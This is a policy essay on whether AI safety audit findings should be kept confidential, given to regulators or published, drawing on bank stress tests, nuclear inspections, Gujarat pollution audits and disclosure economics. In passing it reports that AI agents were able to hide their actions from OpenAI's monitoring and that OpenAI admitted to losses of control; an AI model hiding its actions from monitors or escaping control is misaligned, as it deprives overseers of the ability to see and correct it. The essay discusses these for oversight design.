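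Supporters can reply that a confidential audit can still have consequences. If a developer is late in fixing a problem, the auditor could tell the developer's board, then an insurer or a group of other developers. The audit contract could also let the auditor publish the findings if the developer missed a deadline. These precautions are sensible, but each works by threatening to tell more people, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep the findings private.

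The nuclear precedent also depended on conditions that AI lacks. The regulator could close a plant, and its inspectors could read INPO's evaluations on site. No US agency has comparable power to stop a developer from running a dangerous model. Most electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an executive who learned of another plant's bad rating couldn't use it to win customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same businesses.

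From the late 1990s, companies that sold electricity in competitive markets bought about half of US reactors. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety didn't get worse after the sales. But electricity customers can't choose which reactor their power comes from, so reactor owners still had little to gain commercially from a competitor's bad safety rating. A business choosing an AI agent would find such a rating very useful, so a rival developer would be tempted to leak it.

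AI developers increasingly suffer for one another's failures. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, and the non-profits' November suit names five companies. This may give developers a reason to press a careless rival to improve, though they don't yet have a jointly owned insurer that would make them pay for that rival's accidents.

Security rarely justifies withholding a conclusion, because an auditor can report that a monitoring system fails without explaining how to defeat it. But sometimes the conclusion itself is dangerous. If an auditor reports that a developer's model weights are on a badly protected server, thieves know what to look for. The auditor can usually avoid this by delaying the report until the developer secures the server. If the flaw is in a model that anyone can download, the developer can't recall the copies, so the auditor might have to withhold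 the details permanently.

If the aim is to protect developers from lawsuits, even an audit's conclusion should stay secret, because plaintiffs want it most. But a person harmed by a known flaw has a strong claim to learn that the developer knew about it. Secrecy is easier to defend if the developer would otherwise refuse the audit, because without the audit nobody would have found the flaw. But from 2028 the largest developers won't be able to refuse audits in Illinois.

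## The case for giving full findings to regulators and a summary to the public

A developer's board, a regulator and a customer don't all need the same document. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving the full audit report to the developer's board and relevant executives, and "in some cases" to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The developer could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

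The public summary would have a standard format covering the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. If the developer and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator, or a standard-setting body once one exists, would decide. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the developer decides what to redact, and officials get the same redacted copy as everyone else.

The auditor's statement guards against deception by selective emphasis, which redaction rules don't prevent. A developer could publish a summary that contains nothing false but has ten paragraphs on minor successes and half a sentence on the failure that most worried the auditor. An auditor who can refuse to sign has some power over the wording. But the refusal would have to be public. Otherwise, the developer could publish the summary unsigned, and readers might not learn why.

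### Why supporters favour different versions

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust in AI companies, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Under the tiered scheme, a hospital choosing an AI agent learns what the auditor concluded and how thorough the audit was, but rivals and attackers don't see the evidence. A regulator with the full report can question the reasoning and, if the law allows, order the developer to fix problems.

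In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accepted a similar compromise for their own warnings. They wrote that AI companies had only weak duties to share risk information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they agreed that employees should raise concerns confidentially once they have an adequate anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Until then, they wanted protection for employees who go public after other routes have failed. The same condition makes sense for audits, since secrecy is easier to accept when someone outside the company can act on the findings.

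The compromise has drawbacks. Independent experts couldn't re-examine the auditor's evidence the way Ho and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades. And a developer that fears penalties more than publicity would be almost as guarded with the auditor as if the full findings were public.

Anthropic's safety policy already set different levels of disclosure for different audiences before the company rewrote it in February 2026. The company promised summaries of its risk reports to the public, redacted summaries to ordinary staff, and results to its board and government bodies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy 90% for sharing results with the relevant people but 50% for replication by third parties, because the policy didn't require it. Without an independent check, the results are of limited use to the people who receive them.

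### Confidential bank ratings and public stress tests

Banking is a useful comparison because US regulators keep one assessment of each large bank secret and publish another.

Examiners give every bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank's directors see the rating but its investors and customers don't, and the bank may not publish even a good one. If banks could publish their ratings, those with good ones would, and people would soon infer that the rest had bad ones. A tiered scheme for AI would have the same problem, because a developer with an excellent full report would want to release it.

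One reason for the secrecy is that examiners rely on bankers to speak frankly. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that publishing the results of routine examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. But Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, told Congress in 2001 that the ratings should be public, and still held that view in 2009.

The public assessment is the stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes that year's test, which assumed 12% unemployment and a fall of more than half in share prices. The Federal Reserve published each bank's projected capital and its losses on each type of loan.

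Publishing results puts pressure on the regulator as well as the banks. Depositors who know the results will be public have less reason to suspect that the regulator is hiding bad news about a weak bank. An AI regulator that received audits in private would need another way to earn this trust.

### How disclosure can destroy useful risk-sharing

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make people worse off by preventing them from insuring against risks. For example, nobody will insure a house once everyone knows it is on fire. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) applies this idea to banks.

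In a simplified version of their model, each of ten banks needs assets worth at least $100 million to avoid a run by its depositors. Eight have $110 million and two have $80 million, but only the regulator knows which is which. The banks can agree to pool their gains and losses, so that each ends up with the average of $104 million and none fails. If the regulator publishes the figures in advance, the eight strong banks have no reason to include the weak ones, and those two fail.

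In a crisis, some disclosure helps. Suppose only four banks have $110 million and the other six have $80 million. The average is now $92 million, so pooling can't save all ten. But the regulator could announce a group of six banks, four strong and two weak, with an average of exactly $100 million. These six could pool their assets and survive. If the regulator published everything or nothing, only the four strong banks would survive.

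This argument is much weaker for AI audits. In the example, secrecy saves the weak banks because the danger comes from how depositors would react to a loss. But an unsafe model can cause harm even if nobody knows it is unsafe. Developers might want a joint insurer to cover their lawsuits, and a bad public audit could make one of them uninsurable, but the threat of higher premiums also gives developers a reason to improve. The closest equivalent to a bank run would be attackers rushing to exploit an unrepaired flaw. That would justify delaying publication until the flaw is repaired, but not permanent secrecy.

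Goldstein and Sapra also think regulators should give little weight to the claim that disclosure helps a company's competitors. Its rivals gain what the company loses, so society may lose little overall. In AI, society could lose more if the information helped rivals build more dangerous models, or if disclosure led developers to look for fewer flaws. But a developer that only fears losing customers to a safer rival has a weak case for secrecy.

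### What happened when regulators published bank results in 2009

In spring 2009, investors feared that some of the largest US banks were insolvent. Regulators tested 19 of them, gave the banks their results privately in late April and published the results on 7 May. Before the results came out, Hennessey (2009), a former White House economic adviser, supported publication in *Should bank stress test results be public*. He thought it had a small chance of causing a panic and a much larger chance of making markets better informed.

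The panic didn't happen. Regulators told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion, and the Treasury promised to provide any capital they couldn't raise from investors. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse when the results came out. A public AI audit might be similarly useful if customers already suspected a weakness but didn't know how serious it was.

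Publication could also discourage outsiders from doing their own research. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied several rounds of US bank stress tests and found no evidence of this, although the results moved share prices and increased trading. Heitz and Wheeler nevertheless call the question open in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures*.

Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the 2009 test succeeded largely because regulators had committed themselves in advance. They had announced what a bank needed to pass, what a failing bank would have to do and how they would respond. Europe's 2010 tests lacked this credibility. The Treasury's backing must have helped too, because it gave banks that did badly a way to survive. An AI regulator could copy the advance commitments by setting deadlines for repairs before any audit began, but it couldn't supply the repairs the way the Treasury could supply money.

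The Federal Reserve has since changed how much it publishes. In June 2020 it released only combined results across banks from an extra analysis of the pandemic's effects on them. In *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected that investors who can't tell which banks are weak may pull their money from sound ones too. In October 2025 the Fed proposed disclosing more about its methods and taking public comment on its models and each year's scenarios.

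Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* reports that Goldstein and Sapra recommended keeping the stress-test models secret so that banks don't "study to the test". They wanted each bank's risks published in detail instead, to help investors spot a bank that had adjusted its business just to pass. Their advice would suit AI audits too, because an auditor can publish the results and how demanding the test was without publishing the questions.

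### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on audits that go to a regulator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

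In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around two cities. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant's choice | Random |
| Payment | From the plant, averaging about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
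| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Recipients of the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |

The researchers also re-checked a sample of the standard audits and found that 29% falsely reported emissions within the legal limit. The misreporting was worse for some pollutants. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but standard audits showed only 7% over it.

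Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate partly depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

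Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations, since an honest report exposed the worst polluters to the most severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

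Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the results, and re-checks alone would still leave auditors a reason to please clients who might rehire them. Auditors reported markedly higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. This evidence is less reliable because the bonus started for all the reformed audits at once.

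The package didn't include publishing reports or sending them to the regulator, which received them from both groups. The experiment shows that reports to a regulator can change companies' behaviour without publication if the reports are honest and the regulator punishes serious violations. It doesn't show whether publication would have worked better.

It also shows how little a regulator may achieve with reports it can't trust. Greenstone (2013) writes that polluting plants asked a court to end the ordinary audits because the regulator wasn't using them. According to 3ie (2019), after the experiment the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and expert re-checks in 2012, but didn't introduce them until January 2015.

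Illinois developers will choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, so sending the state full reports wouldn't by itself make the auditors report honestly. Checking an audit would also be harder than in Gujarat, where technicians could take another sample from the same chimney. A second auditor would need access to the same version of the model and the same internal records.

### Objections to relying on a regulator

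A regulator may not understand the full findings. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and want private auditors to do the technical work so that the system doesn't rely entirely on government expertise. The regulator would still need a few people who could tell a serious flaw from a minor one and recognise a weak audit.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) presents a model of bank supervision which implies that a regulator's weak expertise is a reason to publish more. In the model, a regulator that keeps results confidential has to be lenient to get honest information from banks. Publication has drawbacks, including excessive capital requirements, but is the better choice when the regulator's own estimates are relatively inaccurate. An AI regulator would depend less on the developer's honesty if an independent auditor supplied the information. But if the auditor mostly relied on what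 the developer said, as at the lowest assurance level, the regulator would still depend on the developer's honesty.

Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise, as an FAA supervisor did when he let Southwest keep flying uninspected planes. Secrecy makes this easier to hide. Requiring the auditor to send the full report to a second authority would help, provided the two authorities didn't answer to the same official.

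Leaks are also a danger. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had accessed officials' emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. A regulator holding several developers' full audit reports would be an even better target, because one break-in could expose weaknesses across the industry. The regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting the most dangerous evidence, such as working attack methods, at the developer's offices instead of keeping copies. US nuclear inspectors have long read INPO's confidential evaluations this way.

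Public-records requests are easier to deal with. Federal law specifically exempts bank examination reports, and legislators could write a similar exemption for AI audits, as Illinois already has. Without one, a federal agency would probably have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and might have to argue in court over individual passages. The exemption shouldn't cover the public summary or the fact that the regulator has received a report.

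The hardest problem is a government that understands a finding and does nothing. It may be a customer of the developer, want its own country's companies to stay ahead, or prefer to avoid bad news before an election. It can also just be slow to act, as supervisors were with Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Depositors hadn't seen these warnings. Publishing them might have started the run sooner, but it might also have made the bank's managers and supervisors act while there was still time.

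### What the public summary must contain

Brundage and colleagues would publish the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which describe a developer's position at the time of the audit. Outsiders also need to know what should happen next so that they can tell if it doesn't happen.

The summary could list each serious finding under a permanent number, with a short description, its severity and a repair deadline. For the flaw that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring, the entry could state that agents were able to hide their actions, without explaining how. If even a short description would help attackers, the developer could withhold it temporarily and still publish the number, severity and deadline.

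The auditor would then confirm each repair, and the list would show the date. If a deadline passed without confirmation, a journalist with no technical training could ask the developer and the regulator why. This would also give the regulator a reason to press for the repair before anyone asked.

The list needs a permanent public location, because a developer could otherwise replace an old summary with a more flattering one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a live "assurance tracker", a website where an oversight body would list each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. They also want conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, which would stop a developer from advertising a good result for a system it had since altered.

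The public summary should also disclose disagreements. The Financial Express writer would let an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what is too dangerous to publish, but the public record would still include the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of any material disagreement. If the developer disputed a finding and refused to fix the problem, readers would at least know that the matter was unresolved.

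The regulator should publish the date on which it received the full report and any formal action it took. US bank regulators publish formal enforcement orders while keeping ratings secret, and the accounting regulator publishes some criticisms of audit firms only if the firms don't fix them within a year. But a regulator that never issues an order has nothing to publish, as was the case with Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. With a list of missed deadlines, the public could see when the regulator had not acted.

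## Whether developers disclose unfavourable findings voluntarily

Rules on public summaries and repair deadlines would add little if developers already published their bad results. According to an economic argument from 1981, developers would do so if publishing were free and customers knew there was something to publish. Frontier AI often meets neither condition.

### How silence unravels

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about it on the label, but he can leave the label vague or blank. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because with seven the seller could have promised at least seven and charged more. The buyer likewise concludes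 that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller might as well write the true number.

Grossman found that in this setting a law requiring disclosure would achieve nothing that a law against lying didn't, even if the seller had no competitors. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

The argument also applies to audits. Suppose an auditor gives each developer a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody published, customers would expect 50 from everyone, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 25, so any of them above 25 would publish too. The next average would be 12.5, and this would continue until every developer scoring above zero had published.

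### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost to this argument. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by *c* points, perhaps because rivals learn something useful from the report. If every developer below some score *x* stays silent, customers expect *x*/2 from a silent developer. A developer that scores exactly *x* is indifferent between publishing, which gets it *x* − *c*, and staying silent, which gets it *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*.

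If *c* is 15, the lowest 30% of developers stay silent and customers value each of them at 15. A developer with a score of 29 would net 14 by publishing, so it stays silent. Customers value the silent developers correctly on average, but they can't tell this developer from one that scored 2. If the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes.

Assuming uniform scores simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) derives a cut-off for scores that follow a bell curve, and that cut-off also rises with the cost.

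In the model, developers also have a reason to negotiate confidentiality before an audit begins. A developer that doesn't yet know its score can expect customers to value it at 50 on average under any disclosure policy, because customers' estimates are right on average. With a cost of 15, it would publish 70% of the time, for an average loss of 10.5 points. It would do better to commit to silence in advance, even if it had no particular reason to fear the result. Customers who knew about the contract couldn't treat the silence as bad news, because the developer had agreed to it before seeing the score.

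### When customers don't know about the audit

Companies also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why. In the version of Dye's model that Jiang presents, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

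For AI audits, let *p* be the chance that a developer has had an audit, and assume for now that publishing is free. Customers see a silent group made up of two kinds of developer. Those without an audit average 50. Those hiding a score below the cut-off *y* average *y*/2. Customers pay the average for the whole group, and a developer publishes only if its score is higher than that. The cut-off therefore satisfies

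*y* = [50(1 − *p*) + *py*²/200] / [(1 − *p*) + *py*/100],

which gives

*y* = 100 · √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If half of developers have had an audit, those that scored below about 41 don't publish their results. If 90% have, the cut-off falls to about 24. The table also shows the effect of a 15-point penalty for publishing.

| Chance of an audit | Cost of publishing | Audited developers that stay silent | Score customers expect from a silent developer |
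|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | None, except at zero | 0 |
| Certain | 15 | Below 30 | 15 |
| 90% | None | Below 24 | 24 |
| 90% | 15 | Below 42 | 27 |
| 50% | None | Below 41 | 41 |
| 50% | 15 | Below 57 | 42 |

In the last row, even some developers with above-average scores say nothing.

More audits can initially lead to more hidden results. When publishing is free and half of developers have been audited, about 21 in every 100 developers are hiding a bad score. This rises to 25 when 75% have been audited, and is still about 22 at 90%. As audits spread, each audited developer becomes more likely to publish, but there are also more audited developers.

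Publishing only the fact that an audit took place is much more effective. Once customers know that a developer has been audited, *p* is 1 for that developer, and its cut-off falls to zero if publishing the findings is free, or to 30 if it costs 15 points. The announcement needn't contain any finding, trade secret or description of a flaw. Even the proposed exit clause for embedded assessments would therefore make silence more suspicious, because it lets a developer block the findings but not the purpose and dates of the work.

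If audits are voluntary, making every audit public knowledge would weaken developers' incentive to get one. Suppose again that half of developers have audits, in secret, and that publishing is free. An audited developer can publish a good score or hide a bad one, so customers value it at about 59 on average, compared with 41 for a developer without an audit. If every audit were public knowledge, both would average 50, and a developer would have no commercial reason to pay an auditor except to find faults it could fix.

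That conclusion assumes that developers know no more than customers about their own safety before the audit. If developers have a good idea of how they would score, customers can take a refusal to be audited as a sign of poor safety, and safer developers would still want an audit. A legal duty to be audited avoids the problem, which is a reason to combine public notice of audits with a requirement like the one in Illinois.

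### Where frontier AI differs from the models

Grossman assumed that anyone could easily check what the seller disclosed. Customers can't repeat a test on an unreleased model the way they can count apples, and an audit finding is rarely a single number. If a developer truthfully announced only that outside experts had tested its model, Grossman's buyers would assume the worst result consistent with that statement, but many real customers would probably be reassured.

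*The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies that don't forecast their earnings, models what happens when share prices react too little to silence. Investors then treat silence as better news than it is, so companies are under less pressure to disclose. In the audit example, if customers valued silent developers midway between 50 and their true average, every developer below 33 would stay silent, even if publishing were free and everyone knew about the audits.

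A good reputation can also lead a developer to withhold bad results. Jiang shows that the cut-off for disclosure rises when investors start with more favourable expectations. Suppose customers believe that a trusted developer's score lies between 50 and 100, and that there is an even chance it has had an audit. It would withhold any score below about 71, whereas a developer whose score could be anywhere from 0 to 100 would publish a 60. Developers with the strongest safety reputations may therefore have the most to lose by publishing a mediocre audit.

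Jiang's notes suggest that companies are more likely to disclose bad news after an outsider or another company in the industry reveals some, because staying silent then looks worse. This fits the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI allowed a detailed outside report on an attack that the victim had already detected.

A developer may even keep quiet about good news. Harbaugh and To (2017) show in *False Modesty* that when audiences have some information of their own, the weakest of those with good news have the most reason to disclose it, so disclosure can look like weakness. For example, a leading developer might not advertise a clean audit against a lenient safety framework, because customers would wonder why it needed to. Customers could then mistake developers that failed the audit for strong ones that stayed silent. Harbaugh and To find that everyone discloses if the standard is hard enough,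 if the grades are fine enough, or if people expect little of those who stay silent.

The models also assume that customers will pay for more safety, but customers have less reason to do so when most of the harm would fall on other people. If a score of 80 earned a developer no more than a score of 20, the developer would have no reason to hide a bad result or to publish it.

### Choosing the most favourable auditor

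A developer can also mislead customers with an accurate report by hiring several auditors and publishing only the best result. Suppose three auditors give independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each auditor's score averages 50, but the highest of the three averages 75. With *n* auditors, the highest score averages 100*n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 83 for five auditors. A customer who thought there had been only one audit would overestimate the developer's safety, although no auditor had done anything wrong.

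This example exaggerates the effect, because completely independent scores would contain no information about the developer. If the developer's true score were 50 and every auditor's score fell within ten points of it, with all errors in that range equally likely, the best of three scores would average only 55. Shopping for an auditor is most useful to a developer when auditors disagree widely.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued in 2009 that issuers of complicated securities have more reason to collect several credit ratings and publish the most flattering. Rating agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by approaching several of them, but they disagree more about complicated securities. Auditing an AI developer is more like rating a complicated security. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors use different threat models, scoring rules and test procedures,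 and that the criteria for passing are often implicit.

More auditors would give developers more choice but wouldn't necessarily make audits more informative. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, a theoretical study of credit ratings, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor find that society sometimes benefits from more competition among rating agencies and sometimes from less.

A developer can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees the most worrying evidence, or end an engagement early when the first results look bad. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public record of every audit a developer begins, including those it abandons, would at least let customers see how many reports were missing. It would help less if the developer had chosen an auditor known for leniency.

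### Why broad grades can attract more developers

An exact score may deter a developer that would accept a broader grade. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study an organisation that wants to inform the public but can grade only companies that volunteer. They assume that applying for a grade has a fixed cost, similar to the cost of publishing in the earlier example.

With a cost of 15 and exact scores, developers below 30 don't take part. If the organisation instead gives everyone between 15 and 30 the same pass grade, and still publishes exact scores of 30 and above, the developers that pass average 22.5 and those that stay out average 7.5. The difference of 15 is just enough to cover the cost, so the share of silent developers falls from 30% to 15%. Customers can't tell a 16 from a 29, but they couldn't with exact scores either, because neither developer would have taken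 part. The average squared error in customers' estimates falls by three quarters.

If developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best pass mark for a pass-or-fail grade is 50, and customers learn more from that grade than from exact scores only if being graded costs more than about 31. The grade is more useful when most developers are fairly safe. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example of such a case, no developer would volunteer for an exact score at a cost above 33, but some would still apply for a pass grade at costs approaching 67.

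Environmental labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading information for 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, and only five gave exact grades or used more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels they found did so. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives an appliance's energy use.

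Their result is compatible with Harbaugh and To's conclusion that finer grades encourage disclosure, because the two models deal with different problems. Broad grades help when the cost of taking part keeps mediocre companies away, while fine grades help when strong companies don't want to be seen boasting about an easy pass. A scheme with a broad lower grade and precise upper ones would address both problems.

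This is a reason to accept broad grades in a voluntary scheme, at least at first. It doesn't justify vague reports under the Illinois law, because the largest developers won't be able to opt out of it.

### What AI developers have reported so far

The evidence is indirect because nobody can count the bad findings that developers have hidden. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026 and found that public reporting on outside assessments was sparse and inconsistent. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently referred to outside assessments but didn't name the organisations that carried them out, and readers usually couldn't tell whether the assessors were free to discuss their work.

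Dye's model predicts that developers will withhold unfavourable findings under these conditions, because a reader who doesn't know which audits took place can't tell whether a report is missing. Brundage and colleagues add that assessors nearly always worked under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. They accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but think this explains only part of the gap in disclosure.

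Their review has limits as evidence because some of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. It also came out in the month SB 53's reporting rules took effect, and well before OpenAI signed its November agreements, so reporting may since have improved.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure more broadly, scoring AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new questions and companies added to the index that year. The low average gives no sign that companies that said little came under growing pressure to say more, as the theory of unravelling predicts.

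The index found that companies usually publish some results of their risk tests. They disclose less about their methods and how outsiders were involved, and often too little for anyone to reproduce the results. A developer that publishes a favourable result without the method benefits from a claim that is hard to challenge.

All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked near the middle. The researchers who compiled it suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to reach a high one. That would fit a market in which customers punish conspicuous secrecy but pay nothing extra for openness, whereas in Verrecchia's model the best companies publish and only the worst stay silent. The index can't settle which account is right, because it measures how much companies disclose, not how much bad news they have.

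Incidents provide more direct evidence. Press accounts of California's lawsuit suggest that OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the losses of control that it admitted to the state. Some of the others may have been minor or still under investigation, but a gap this large still isn't what unravelling predicts.

Developers have allowed outsiders to publish unfavourable findings. METR and Redwood reported a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models and published the results. In both cases the developers agreed to outside scrutiny before they knew the results. This shows that some developers will accept the risk of bad publicity in advance, but not that they would disclose a bad result that they were free to keep secret.

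### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried making companies publish audits of a different kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have posted a summary of the audit on their website. They must also notify job candidates or employees.

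The audit's main result is an "impact ratio". If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The summary must give the ratios by race and sex, so an applicant can at least see whether the software selects some groups less often.

Few employers have posted audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that 19 appeared in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a team led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports.

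These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some used no hiring software, and each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. An employer might conclude that a tool merely assists its recruiters and so doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that had a bad audit and kept it secret, or from one that ignored the law. Wright's team called this "null compliance", because no one can tell from a missing report whether the employer had to publish one.

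The incentives to publish are also weak. Fines start at $500, while publishing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Job applicants have less power than the customers in Grossman's model, because most can't afford to turn down an employer over its choice of software. Some employers may therefore find it cheaper not to publish, even though the law nominally requires it.

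Illinois should do better than New York at getting reports published. Its revenue and computing thresholds cover only a few well-known companies, so a missing report would be obvious, and its maximum fine for a first violation is 2,000 times New York's starting fine. But developers in Illinois will still decide what to redact, much as employers in New York decide whether the law applies to them, and readers may find it just as hard to tell whether an omission is legitimate.

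### Whether customers, insurers or investors reward disclosure

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to bring commercial benefits. A business could rely on a shared audit instead of testing every model itself, and could later cite it to show that it had chosen its supplier carefully. Developers with good results would then win contracts from less careful rivals that make the same safety claims at lower cost. The prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence that customers already behave this way. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which suggests they don't expect private demand to be enough.

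Computer security audits offer some evidence that commercial pressure can lead developers to disclose findings voluntarily. Leading AI developers already pay for SOC 2 audits, which examine how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for these reports before signing a contract, so a supplier without one can lose sales. But companies normally share the reports with customers under a confidentiality agreement and don't publish them. If AI safety audits developed in the same way, large customers would learn about unfavourable findings but the public wouldn't.

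Insurers may have a stronger reason to distinguish between developers, because they pay when something goes wrong. Some have instead excluded AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will supply the data insurers need, and point to a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company, under which businesses using audited models would get better terms. Two of the company's staff co-wrote the review, so this hope is partly about their own product. However, insurers, like large customers, can ask to see audits privately.

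A fund considering a large stake in a developer can demand the full audit report before investing. It may then prefer the report to stay confidential, since publication could reduce the value of its investment. Small shareholders in a listed company would depend much more on what the company publishes.

Grossman also considered products whose quality customers can't check before buying. A seller can offer a warranty against a problem that customers would notice later, such as a car breaking down, and customers will take a partial warranty as a sign of poor quality. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate businesses whenever its agents deleted their files. A careless developer would find that promise expensive, so customers could learn something about how careful a developer was from whether it offered this, without reading an audit. Such a promise wouldn't work for a catastrophe,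 because most of the victims wouldn't be customers and the damage could cost more than the developer was worth.

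## Whether disclosure treats similar developers alike

In this section, disclosure is fair if developers whose models and safeguards carry about the same risk face about the same scrutiny and the same consequences. A developer has less reason to hide a bad finding if rivals with the same fault also have to publish theirs, and has a legitimate complaint if those rivals don't.

Disclosure can treat similar developers differently in three ways. One developer may have an audit while a similar rival has none. Both may have audits, but one auditor may be much more thorough. Or both auditors may find the same thing and describe it differently. A disclosure regime can also be unfair by treating a careful developer and a careless one alike, which usually happens when audit findings are kept secret.

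### Two developers with the same failure rate

Suppose that developers A and B each sell an AI agent that makes a serious mistake, such as deleting files it should keep, in 5% of trials. A lets its auditor run 100 trials, and B allows only 20. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* trials is 0.95ⁿ, so A's auditor has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one mistake and B's auditor has a 64.2% chance.

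If the auditors publish only whether they found a serious failure, there is a 36% chance that A looks faulty and B looks clean, and less than a 0.5% chance of the reverse. A would be at a disadvantage because it allowed more testing. Even if B's agent failed twice as often as A's, B would get a clean report 12% of the time, compared with 0.6% for A.

Publishing the failure rate and the number of trials helps. The published rate would average 5% for both developers, although B's would depend more on luck because its auditor ran only 20 trials. B would have a 36% chance of showing no failures and a 26% chance of showing a rate of 10% or more. But a reader who knew the number of trials could tell that a clean result was weak evidence. By the usual 95% standard, 20 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

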